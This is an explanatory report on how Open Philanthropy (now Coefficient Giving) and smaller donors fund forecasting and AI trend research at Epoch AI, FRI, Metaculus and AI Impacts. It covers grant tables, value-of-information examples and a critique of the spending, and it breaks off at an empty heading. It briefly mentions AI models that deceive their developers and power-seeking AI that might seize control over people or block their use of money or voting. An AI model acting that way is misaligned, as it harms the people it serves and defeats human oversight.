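# Philanthropic funding of forecasting and AI trend research

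## The organisations, their funders and the sums

Since the mid-2010s, a few philanthropic funders have paid for research on how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and how it may affect society. The largest by far is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, Good Ventures pays them, and both publish short notices of the amount, date and purpose. Four recipients appear repeatedly in those notices: AI Impacts, Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and Epoch AI.

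Judgmental forecasting estimates the probability of future events from people's considered judgement, usually by combining many forecasts. AI trend research measures and extrapolates quantities such as cost, benchmark scores, data centres, revenue and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Both inform AI timelines, which are probability estimates of when AI will reach a stated level. A common choice is transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

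### Five kinds of work

AI Impacts, a small research group, surveys people who publish papers on AI about what they expect from the field. It published results from 2,778 of them in January 2024, and that December it released a reanalysis with new charts and open code. Open Philanthropy had put $345,000 towards an expert survey in August 2023, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The respondents know how AI systems work, but the survey records only their beliefs, and few of them have a record of past forecasts that anyone could check.

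Epoch AI bases its work on measurements. In its first notice about the organisation, *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, Open Philanthropy said that Epoch investigated trends in machine learning and forecast the development of transformative AI. A year later, Open Philanthropy described a somewhat wider brief, covering the pace of progress and the "subsequent economic impacts" of advanced AI. More recent grants have paid for specific products, including a public tracker of data centres and improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark for AI models. Neil Thompson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which works in the same field, received $2.9 million over four years to model the trends and impacts of AI and computing, according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2023)*.

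Metaculus runs a public website on which forecasters enter probabilities for questions about world events. The site combines the entries into one forecast and scores the forecasters once the answer is known. Organisations can also commission forecasting services from Metaculus, including tournaments on a subject of their choice. Open Philanthropy has supported other platforms and software. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"* lists $3.4 million to the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, for a forecasting platform, and $550,000 to Sage for software tools.

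FRI grew out of the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. His earlier Good Judgment Project popularised the word "superforecaster" for a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. Open Philanthropy gave Tetlock $500,000 in March 2016, citing a "compelling track record" (Good Ventures, *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*). In October 2021 it paid $275,000 for the planning that preceded FRI (Open Philanthropy, *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning*).

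FRI's best-known early project was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of global catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. Open Philanthropy awarded FRI a $75,000 prize for the write-up. FRI has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks experts questions about AI, and ForecastBench, which tests how well language models forecast. In a reply to Marcus Abramovitch's Effective Altruism Forum post *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, said that most of its funding has gone to forecasting projects about AI or to automating forecasting research. Some of this work calls for conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a particular event occurs or a government adopts a particular policy.

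The last kind of work is the long analytical report, in which one writer or a small team spends months building an argument or a quantitative model to answer a single large question, such as when transformative AI will arrive. Several came from Open Philanthropy's own staff, including Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who also investigated the 2020 grant to AI Impacts. The funder has also bought similar work from outsiders. It gave $225,000 to contest winners in August 2023, according to its *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, and paid Epoch $188,558 for "worldview investigations" about AI. It has also combined the methods, paying Good Judgment Inc., a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, $231,000 for a forecasting review on power-seeking AI, meaning AI systems that might try to gain control over people and resources.

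### What "cross-cutting" means

Many grants to prevent catastrophe target a single danger. Open Philanthropy gave the MIT Media Lab $890,000 over three years for research on screening DNA synthesis orders securely. Companies make strands of DNA to order, and screening is meant to catch an order for pieces of a dangerous virus before the company ships it. If the research succeeds, it will make one route to an engineered pandemic harder, but it won't address other dangers, such as an AI model that deceives its developer or mass unemployment.

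A grant to Epoch or FRI pays for cross-cutting capacity, meaning knowledge, tools or staff that support work on many risks instead of one. It doesn't directly prevent any disaster, so whether it is worth making depends on the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect a decision to turn out after learning something first. For example, the same estimate of when AI will be able to design a virus could help a biosecurity team choose its next project, a regulator draft a reporting rule and a funder decide how quickly to spend.

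Some grants address more kinds of risk than others. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the April 2023 grant to Metaculus under both AI risk and biosecurity, Epoch's grant from the same month under AI risk alone, and a $7.8 million grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme under biosecurity alone. Epoch's data can serve work on misaligned systems, misuse, accidents or job losses, but these are all risks from AI, whereas Metaculus can host questions on anything. A year earlier, Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* gave the grant's purpose as better planning against "extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens". These labels show what the funder hoped for when it made each grant, but they are not evidence that a biosecurity team ever used a Metaculus forecast.

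### The main grants

Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) announced $32,000 for AI Impacts to spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy renewed this general support in 2018 with $100,000 over two years and added $50,000 in 2020. By June 2022 the grant had risen to $364,893, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support*. It then gave $620,000 over two years, or $310,000 a year, in a grant that Good Ventures dates to August 2023. That total is about 19 times the first grant.

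Metaculus also started small, with a $100,000 contract on the future of machine learning. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* credits the recommendation to Carl Shulman, an outside investigator. Three years later Metaculus received $5.5 million. FRI has received two large awards, each a pair of grants over three years. The first, described in Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*, paid for a new platform and for tests of forecasting techniques. The second, described in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, funds research on how to forecast existential risks, estimates of those risks, and a search for early warning signals.

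Epoch AI's own *Funders* is the fullest record of its funding. It lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including nine from Coefficient Giving, some under its former name, Open Philanthropy. The table lists these with the other main grants. Its 2024 Metaculus entry comes from Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Funder | Listed by |
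|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Dec 2016 | $32,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Impacts | June 2018 | $100,000 | General support, two years | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Impacts | Nov 2020 | $50,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Impacts | June 2022 | $364,893 | General support | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy |
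| AI Impacts | Aug 2023 | $620,000 | General support, two years | Open Philanthropy | Good Ventures |
| AI Impacts | Aug 2023 | $345,000 | Expert survey | Open Philanthropy | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus | July 2019 | $100,000 | Forecasts of machine learning | Open Philanthropy | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus | May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Platform and services | Open Philanthropy | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus | April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Platform | Open Philanthropy | Good Ventures |
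| Metaculus | April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Platform | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy |
| FRI | Dec 2022 | $6,305,675 | Science of forecasting, three years | Open Philanthropy | Good Ventures |
| FRI | Feb 2025 | $10,080,000 | General support, three years | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy |
| MIT | July 2023 | $2,911,324 | AI trends and impacts, four years | Open Philanthropy | Good Ventures |
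| RAND | Aug 2024 | $3,400,000 | Forecasting platform | Open Philanthropy | Good Ventures |
| Epoch AI | June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI | Feb 2023 | $188,558 | Worldview investigations | Open Philanthropy | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI | April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support | Open Philanthropy | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI | April 2024 (Good Ventures: Feb 2025) | $4,132,488 | General support, two years | Open Philanthropy | Epoch AI |
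| Epoch AI | March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath improvements | Open Philanthropy | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI | April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI | March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data centre tracker | Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI | July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget | Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI | Oct 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support | Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI |
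| Epoch AI | Jan 2025 | $600,000 | General support | Jaan Tallinn | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI | May and Oct 2026 | $646,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Epoch AI |

Epoch's nine grants from Coefficient Giving total about $47.8 million. About $26.1 million of that came in 2026, and the October grant makes up nearly half of the total. AI Impacts' six grants come to about $1.5 million over seven years, less than a fifteenth of Epoch's October grant. Over the decade, funding has shifted heavily towards measurement.

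Epoch dates the $4,132,488 grant to April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives an award date of February 2025. The amounts match to the dollar, so this is surely one grant, and a total that draws on both lists should count it only once. Neither side explains the difference. Epoch's date fits the roughly yearly pattern of its general support (June 2022, April 2023, April 2025), and it would be a little odd for a funder to make a two-year grant in February and another of twice the size in April. The earlier date is therefore more plausible for the decision, but this is only an inference. The date affects the yearly totals: Epoch received $8.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025 by its own dating, but $12.7 million in 2025 and nothing in 2024 by the funder's.

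### A programme for forecasting, and a separate budget for Epoch

Open Philanthropy made forecasting grants through Luke Muehlhauser's AI governance team for years before it had a forecasting programme. Benjamin Tereick joined in August 2023 to lead the work, and in February 2024 *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced that forecasting had become an official focus area. As of January 2024, the team had two full-time members, Tereick and Javier Prieto. Their remit extended beyond AI and catastrophic risks to Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing portfolio. They also ran forecasting inside Open Philanthropy, where grantmakers often write down predictions about the outcomes of the grants they approve.

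The new programme aimed to supply accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly sway a decision, and to increase uptake, the degree to which decision-makers act on the forecasts they receive. Tereick said the team was "as of yet uncertain about the most promising type of project" and would probably try several. The team later tried a public call for applications, *Request for proposals: AI for forecasting and sound reasoning*, which offered $100,000 to $1 million for projects of six months to two years and stayed open until at least 30 January 2026. The programme became the Forecasting Fund, which Coefficient Giving closed on 30 March 2026, though it continued to make some forecasting grants from other funds.

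Open Philanthropy paid for Epoch's general support out of its budget for potential risks from advanced AI, and did the same for AI Impacts and for Thompson's group at MIT. Roughly, the forecasting team funded judgmental forecasting, and the AI teams funded surveys and trend research. But the AI budget also paid for work by the two main forecasting organisations, through a request for proposals on testing AI agents. Open Philanthropy gave FRI $100,000 towards a forecasting benchmark for language models and Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments between language models and people.

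### Smaller funders

Funders other than Coefficient Giving give modest sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated $34.33 million in 2025. About $29 million of this went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025). Forecasting shared the rest, under $3 million, with causes including fertility, longevity and mathematics research. The Long-Term Future Fund, which often supports individuals, made a $231,608 grant in October 2021 that let Noemi Dreksler spend two years surveying experts and the public about AI.

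Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 96% of the philanthropic money on Epoch AI's donor list, counting only donations whose amounts are public. The other donors gave about $2.2 million in total. They include Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Carl Shulman, who gave $100,000 in 2023 and had recommended the first Metaculus contract four years earlier. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, gave two grants worth $165,000 for tracking AI models in biology. Schmidt Sciences paid for a FrontierMath pilot in December 2025, but Epoch does not give the amount. Epoch also earns income from contracts, some of them with AI companies.

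### Three totals that count different things

People who argue about this spending use very different figures. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* at one stage listed 31 grants totalling "$44+ million", and the later figure for the Forecasting Fund is "$50+ million". This total covers whatever the funder labels as forecasting, and Open Philanthropy's website also applied the label to older grants, including the 2021 planning grant at the University of Pennsylvania and the 2019 Metaculus contract, which had come out of the AI budget. Good Ventures labelled grants differently. Its forecasting list has ten grants from December 2022 to May 2025, which add up to $23.7 million, and omits the $3 million that Metaculus received in April 2023. Adding the three Metaculus awards from before 2024 brings the sum to $32.3 million, which accounts for a good part of the difference.

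Abramovitch, who was for about a year the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, puts the spending by effective altruist funders "near $100M". Abramovitch counts more kinds of recipient: FRI, Metaculus and Sage, but also the Good Judgment Project, the Swift Centre (which conducts and teaches forecasting), Squiggle (a programming language for estimates) and investments in Manifold itself. The figure is an informed insider's estimate, and the post does not itemise it. Abramovitch writes that Sage received millions of dollars, but the two Sage grants on Good Ventures' list total $557,275. The rest may have come from other donors.

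A commenter on the same post gives a third figure, $15.9 million for the Forecasting Fund's grants in 2025 alone. This is believable, because Good Ventures' list shows $10.5 million for the first five months of that year. However, nearly all of the $10.5 million is FRI's award, which has to last three years, so the fund's yearly rate of spending is lower than $15.9 million.

Coefficient Giving alone has given a little over $100 million to judgmental forecasting and AI trend research together: about $50 million through the Forecasting Fund and, outside the fund's total, $47.8 million to Epoch and $4.4 million to AI Impacts and MIT. This sum is close to Abramovitch's number only by coincidence, since nearly half of it went to Epoch, which Abramovitch's post does not list among the recipients.

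## Why forecasts might help against every AI risk

The case for this spending has four steps. People who work on AI risks have to act on guesses about how fast AI will advance and what it will do. Research can improve those guesses, and one published result can serve many decision-makers. Donors have to pay for the research because the results are hard to sell. All four steps must hold for the argument to work, and some have much better support than others.

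### Decisions that depend on unknown facts

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, explained the first step of the argument in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* in late 2020. AI governance means the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how AI affects society. Funders in this field usually pursue intermediate goals, such as tighter regulation, in the hope that transformative AI will then turn out better. For many of these goals, Muehlhauser could not tell whether success would help or hurt. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or they might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might ease political conflict through economic growth, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

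Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" and calculated its effect on a grant's expected value. If a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected value is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If it also has a 20% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units and each unit costs $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm. A funder might therefore pay for research first. A study that reliably identified the harmful case in advance would let the funder withhold the grant in that case, which would bring the expected value back to 40 units.

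Open Philanthropy's list of the governance work it funded began with research on how AI may develop and which goals are worth pursuing. In late 2022, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* still treated limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck. It asked 229 knowledgeable people how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied.

Forecasts can be relevant to every AI risk because the risks depend on some of the same factors. People studying misaligned systems need to know how many years they have, and people worried about misuse need to know when a model could help an amateur make a weapon. The danger of accidents depends on how soon companies let AI run important systems, and job losses depend on how widely employers adopt it. Timeline estimates are the most widely useful forecasts because the speed of progress matters to all four risks, but a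 timeline alone isn't enough to plan for any of them. Josh Rosenberg of FRI lists more uses for forecasts, including estimating biological and cyber risk, AI's benefits (which a regulator must weigh against the risks), and how much a policy such as DNA synthesis screening would achieve.

### Whether research can reduce the uncertainty

In its programme statement, Open Philanthropy relies on Philip Tetlock's finding that selecting good forecasters, training them and combining their answers makes judgmental forecasts more accurate. It also argues that numerical forecasts are useful even without any gain in accuracy, because they can be scored. When officials make only vague predictions, it is hard to judge after a disaster whether they could have seen it coming. Numbers also prevent misunderstanding. Coefficient Giving points out that without one, a listener has to guess whether "probably"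 means 60% or 90%.

Rosenberg applies this reasoning to the economics of AI. Governments may soon spend many billions of dollars responding to AI's economic effects, and economists have great influence over how they spend the money. Some AI researchers think economists badly underestimate those effects. If somebody records each group's predictions now, governments will later know which group to trust. This will be slow, because enough of the predictions must first come true or fail.

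Epoch AI starts from a different problem, unequal access to information about AI. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, argues in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that most of this information will by default stay with a few people close to the technology, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. Collecting public data on models, chips and supercomputers narrows that gap. Somebody already knows these facts, so collecting them is easier than forecasting transformative AI, which Epoch has also aimed to do since its founding and which requires extrapolating from the data as well.

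The evidence is thinnest for long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found little to learn from. Many were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use sometime between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable". Few forecasters gave their confidence as a number, and there was usually no simple method, such as extending a trend line, to compare their forecasts with. Tetlock's studies avoided most of these faults, but most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead. An earlier Tetlock study included questions with horizons of up to 25 years, but few of even the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the results in 2005. The feasibility of long-range forecasting is therefore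 largely untested rather than disproven.

Some supporters reply that long-range accuracy isn't necessary. According to *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, even modest gains in information, limited to the next one to five years, would have a "massive" expected value in lives saved. The paper's preferred method, reciprocal scoring, asks top forecasters to predict one another's judgements, so researchers can score them decades before the real answer is known. But the huge expected value comes mostly from the number of lives at stake, and any activity with a tiny effect on the risk of extinction would look equally good by this calculation. It therefore supports forecasting over doing nothing, but doesn't show that forecasting is better than other work on the same risks.

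### One finding, many users

A database costs about the same to build whether ten people or ten thousand use it, so small benefits to each user can add up to a large one. This makes the work cross-cutting in economic terms. Sevilla says that if people collectively know more about AI, they "will make better decisions on average". Epoch AI takes no position on AI policy and does not lobby, partly to keep its audience wide. Its *Making sense of AI* describes Epoch's aim as producing information that anyone reasoning seriously about AI should start from, whatever their politics.

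Users who make better decisions by their own standards may still increase the risk from AI. An investor might use compute data in deciding to finance a larger training run, which could be a good investment and also increase the risk. Sevilla expects to disagree with some of the decisions that Epoch's work informs, and Epoch is neutral on whether faster AI progress is good. A donor who wants less risk must also believe that the information helps cautious people more than it helps everyone else.

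The other difficulty is that a finding can be useful to everybody without settling anybody's choice. Rosenberg reports that decision-makers often get the most from conditional policy forecasts, such as an estimate of how far a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They also want forecasters to consider confidential documents. Such a forecast fits one decision closely, but it is less useful to others and may never be published. A trend line on a public website reaches more people but fits any one decision less closely. A single piece of research will seldom have much of both advantages, though supporters sometimes claim them together.

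### Why a donor would have to pay

A published forecast is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for others and the publisher cannot keep out people who haven't paid. A business that published forecasts would therefore recover only a little of their value and would produce too few.

Rosenberg thinks prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, do not fill the gap. They have no good way to collect forecasts of what a policy would cause. They also give weak incentives on questions that are very improbable or will take decades to settle, since few traders want to lock up their money for so long. And traders give away an advantage if they explain the reasoning behind their bets, which policymakers usually want to see.

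Epoch AI does sell this kind of research, however. Its list of paid work includes projects for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, the investment firms Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital Global Equities, the UK's technology department and the EU's AI Office. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses the profits to subsidise its public work. It wrote private reports for a British research agency and Sentinel Bio, then published the data behind them.

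Companies and governments will evidently pay for answers to their own questions. Donors are needed to fund questions that have no client, and to make answers public when a client would keep them private. Governments could fund this work too, as they fund economic statistics, so the defensible claim is that markets and governments together supply too little of it. That is enough to justify a grant, but the grant's effect is only the research that would not have appeared without it.

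### What a forecast is worth to a decision

Value of information has an exact definition:

Value of information = (expected value of the best choice after learning) − (expected value of the best choice now)

In symbols, the definition is E[max E(v | a, x)] − max E(v | a), where a is a choice, v is the value it produces and x is what the research finds. Each "max" picks the best choice, and the outer E in the first term averages over the possible findings, weighted by how likely each one is.

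Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes. Programme A builds emergency safeguards for existing AI systems and does most good if transformative AI comes early. Programme B trains new researchers, who need years before they are useful. The funder thinks there is a 40% chance that transformative AI comes early. The numbers below are units of benefit.

| | Early (40%) | Late (60%) | Expected value |
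|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Programme B | 3 | 8 | 6.0 |

Without further research, the funder chooses B, which is worth 6.0. With a perfect forecast, the funder would choose A if the answer was "early" and B if it was "late". That plan is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8, so perfect information is worth 2.8.

Real forecasts are less reliable. A signal that is right 75% of the time, whether the truth is "early" or "late", will read "early" 45% of the time. After that reading, the probability of "early" rises to two-thirds. Programme A is then worth about 7.33 and B only 4.67, so the funder switches to A. After a reading of "late", the probability of "early" drops to about 18%, and the funder stays with B, now worth about 7.09. The expected value across both readings is 7.2, so the signal is worth 1.2, less than half the value of a perfect forecast.

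Programme A is the better choice only if the chance of "early" is above 46%. To raise the funder's estimate from 40% to above that threshold, a signal has to be right more than 56% of the time. A less accurate signal has no value because it wouldn't change the funder's choice. Overrating a signal can be worse than ignoring it. If the funder assumes a signal is right 75% of the time when it is no better than a coin toss, the expected result falls to 5.6.

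How often the funder acts on the signal matters just as much. If it does so only one time in five, perhaps because the board has already settled on a favourite, the gain shrinks from 1.2 to 0.24. A wide audience can compensate. Ten funders in the same position, each acting one time in five, would gain 2.4 between them, twice as much as a single funder who always acted on the signal.

But extra users only help if the signal could change their choices. Suppose the prior chance of "early" is 10%. Programme B is then worth 7.5 and A only 2.8. A reading of "early" raises the probability to 25%, still well below the 46% needed to favour A, so the funder chooses B whatever the signal shows. The same signal that was worth 1.2 is now worth nothing, however many such funders use it. It would need to be right about 89% of the time to change this decision.

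The choice must also still be open. If the funder has already signed a five-year contract for Programme B, even perfect information has no value until the contract ends. Muehlhauser's essay on governance grants describes a case in which research reached powerful people at the right moment. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for work on what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for Ash Carter and the other researchers to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later recalled that they built a consensus among senators in three or four weeks, and the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Muehlhauser uses the case only to show how much technology governance can achieve. It is weak evidence of how often research is so well timed, because people remember the successes.

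### The comparison with think tanks and public data

Rosenberg wants funders to treat "AI measurement" as a separate domain, alongside AI governance, technical safety research and field-building (recruiting people and creating institutions). Part of the argument is that philanthropists and governments are putting billions of dollars into AI policy, so if forecasts change people's views at all, it seems reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that sum on getting those views right.

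If benefits rise in proportion to money, the worked example gives a rough limit on how much a funder could spend on the signal and still come out ahead. The limit is about 4% of the budget for a funder who acts on the signal one time in five, and about 17% for one who always acts on it. For a funder who starts at 10%, the limit is zero. Spending a small fraction of the budget is therefore easy to justify where the research can change the main choices, but not just because the fraction is small.

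To judge whether the money is well spent, Rosenberg suggests comparing forecasting with two kinds of organisation. Some publish data for everybody, such as Epoch and Our World in Data, a website of global statistics. Others are policy think tanks, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The benefits of both kinds are thinly spread and hard to trace. Rosenberg has found most attempts to evaluate such organisations disappointing and wants FRI to do better.

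The comparison with think tanks is fair and explains why evidence is scarce, but it is weak support for funding forecasting if nobody knows how much good think tanks do per dollar. Rosenberg also broadly accepts a critic's point that a programme so focused on AI should compete with other AI grants. This is a demanding standard, because a dollar for forecasting must then do more good than a dollar for, say, safety research.

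A public data project succeeds if many people rely on its numbers, while a think tank's success usually depends on changing policy. Epoch AI belongs with the public data projects, although Sevilla thinks no existing organisation is an exact match. Epoch will estimate how many developers a proposed rule would cover, but it won't recommend the rule. FRI is harder to place because it publishes surveys for general use and also advises governments and AI companies directly.

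### Deciding when to spend

Timelines are most directly useful for deciding when to spend money. A donor can pay for safety work now, or invest the money and pay for more work later, when it may be too late. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice. The milestone in the model is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

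In the model, one donor controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the donor spends some of it on safety research and some on influence over the people who develop AI, while the rest earns interest. Doubling the spending on either one yields much less than double the progress, and influence fades quickly, losing half its value in under three years. Research and influence together produce "preparedness". The chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The donor looks for the spending plan that maximises

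U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t), the timeline, is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and Q(t) is the probability of success if it does. The last factor discounts later successes, by 2% a year in the standard case, mainly to allow for other catastrophes. A shorter timeline puts more weight on early years, so the donor has to be prepared sooner and has less time to earn interest.

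The table shows the best average share of the donor's capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Two of the hard cases have ranges because Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for them.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

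How fast a donor should spend depends heavily on AGI timelines, but also on how hard the problem is. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close and slower spending if it is decades away, probably because a patient donor can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending on AI risk at the time was no more than 3% of capital a year. Every figure in the table is higher, so spending faster was better in all nine cases, and a donor deciding only whether to speed up or slow down did not need a better timeline. The forecast did affect how much faster to spend and how much the choice mattered. At medium difficulty, the best plan beat a steady 4% a year by 39% if the median was 2030, but by only 12% if it was 2050.

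An extension of the model estimates the value of correcting a mistaken timeline, using two forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039. If a donor who is nearly certain of the wrong forecast becomes nearly certain of the right one and changes plans, the modelled chance of success rises by roughly 20% to 40%. A donor whose probabilities move by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing, because small departures from the best plan barely reduce the chance of success. To be valuable in this way, timelines research must be able to overturn a confident opinion.

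All these results depend on about 40 inputs that the user has to supply. Cook, who made the published estimates, spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The estimate of available money was soon wrong. It started from $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community, but $17 billion of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. The model also assumes that the donor cannot delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer expect that its biggest weakness is its poor handling of safety research by other people.

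The conclusion that shorter timelines call for faster spending is more robust than the percentages. It also holds in a separate model, described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, in which donors set a budget once a decade and any money left after AGI still has value to them. Both models show how a forecast could be used to set a budget. For the timeline input, Cook and Corlouer referred users to the Metaculus forecast of October 2022, which had a median of 2040.

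### Choosing which questions to ask

Forecasters' time is limited, so a funder would like them to work on the questions that matter most. FRI tried to find such questions systematically in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), with money from Open Philanthropy. It started with the question of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then looked for earlier events that would be most informative about the answer.

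A conditional tree is a diagram that links earlier events to a final outcome, with a probability at each branch. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that would greatly change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick judgements on all 75, and a smaller set of questions went into a longer survey, in which 11 experts also took part.

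The score for each question combines how far its answer would move a person's estimate with how likely each answer is:

Score = P(yes) × (shift in belief if yes) + P(no) × (shift in belief if no)

McCaslin and colleagues measured the shift using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They then divided the score by the highest score possible for that person, which gives the share of the person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would be expected to remove. An event that would greatly change the person's forecast but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score.

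The superforecasters gave their highest score, 6.3%, to a question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. The second-highest score, 3.6%, went to a question about whether AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from using their money, voting or moving freely by 2030. For comparison, the researchers used ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The highest score among these was 0.28%, for a question about whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence. Among questions due by 2030, FRI's were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Among questions with later dates, FRI's were eleven times as informative, but with so few forecasters that difference could have been chance.

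The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. Quick ratings from the same eight superforecasters had helped determine which of FRI's questions reached the longer survey, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. Many of the high averages also depended on one person with a strong opinion. The method takes a lot of labour, which McCaslin and colleagues suggest reducing with shorter interviews or help from language models.

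A deeper limitation of the score is that McCaslin and colleagues use "value of information" to mean an expected change in belief, whereas in decision theory it means an improvement in a choice. In the worked example with a 10% prior, the 75% signal removes about 15% of the funder's uncertainty about whether transformative AI will come early, which is more than double the score of the best question in FRI's study. Yet the signal has no value to the funder, who picks Programme B either way.

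The score also measures the value of knowing the answer, but the answer to a question about 2050 won't be known until 2050, when it will be too late to make many of the choices it might have informed. A forecast made today gives only part of that information. This favours questions that will resolve soon, even if they score lower.

The wider plan of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) partly addresses the gap between beliefs and choices. In the later steps that McCaslin and colleagues describe, researchers ask experts and forecasters which policies would reduce the risk most and at what cost, then ask policymakers whether the answers are useful. *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts of this kind among the institute's main activities. These forecasts can inform the four payoffs in the worked example (10, 2, 3 and 8), while a timeline forecast only improves on the 40% figure.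 The payoffs are also predictions, and if they are wrong, a funder with a perfect timeline can still choose the wrong programme.

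## The argument that the money has bought too little

In late April 2026, Marcus Abramovitch posted *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He asks the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, to stop funding forecasting. He accepts that forecasts could improve decisions but sees almost no evidence that they have. Many people who work in the field replied.

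Abramovitch would gain status if forecasting proved useful. Once ranked first on Manifold, Abramovitch was still eighth two years after quitting, and had also made a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money. This record makes the argument hard to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding, though it doesn't prove the argument right.

Abramovitch mainly criticizes prediction markets and crowd forecasting, in which many people each spend a little time on a precisely worded question. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, asked whether the criticism also covered longer analytical work. Abramovitch replied that it applied mostly to crowd forecasting but also to *AI 2027*, whose predictions Abramovitch expects to fail even if given twice as long. The post does not discuss Epoch AI's measurements.

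### A tool in search of a problem

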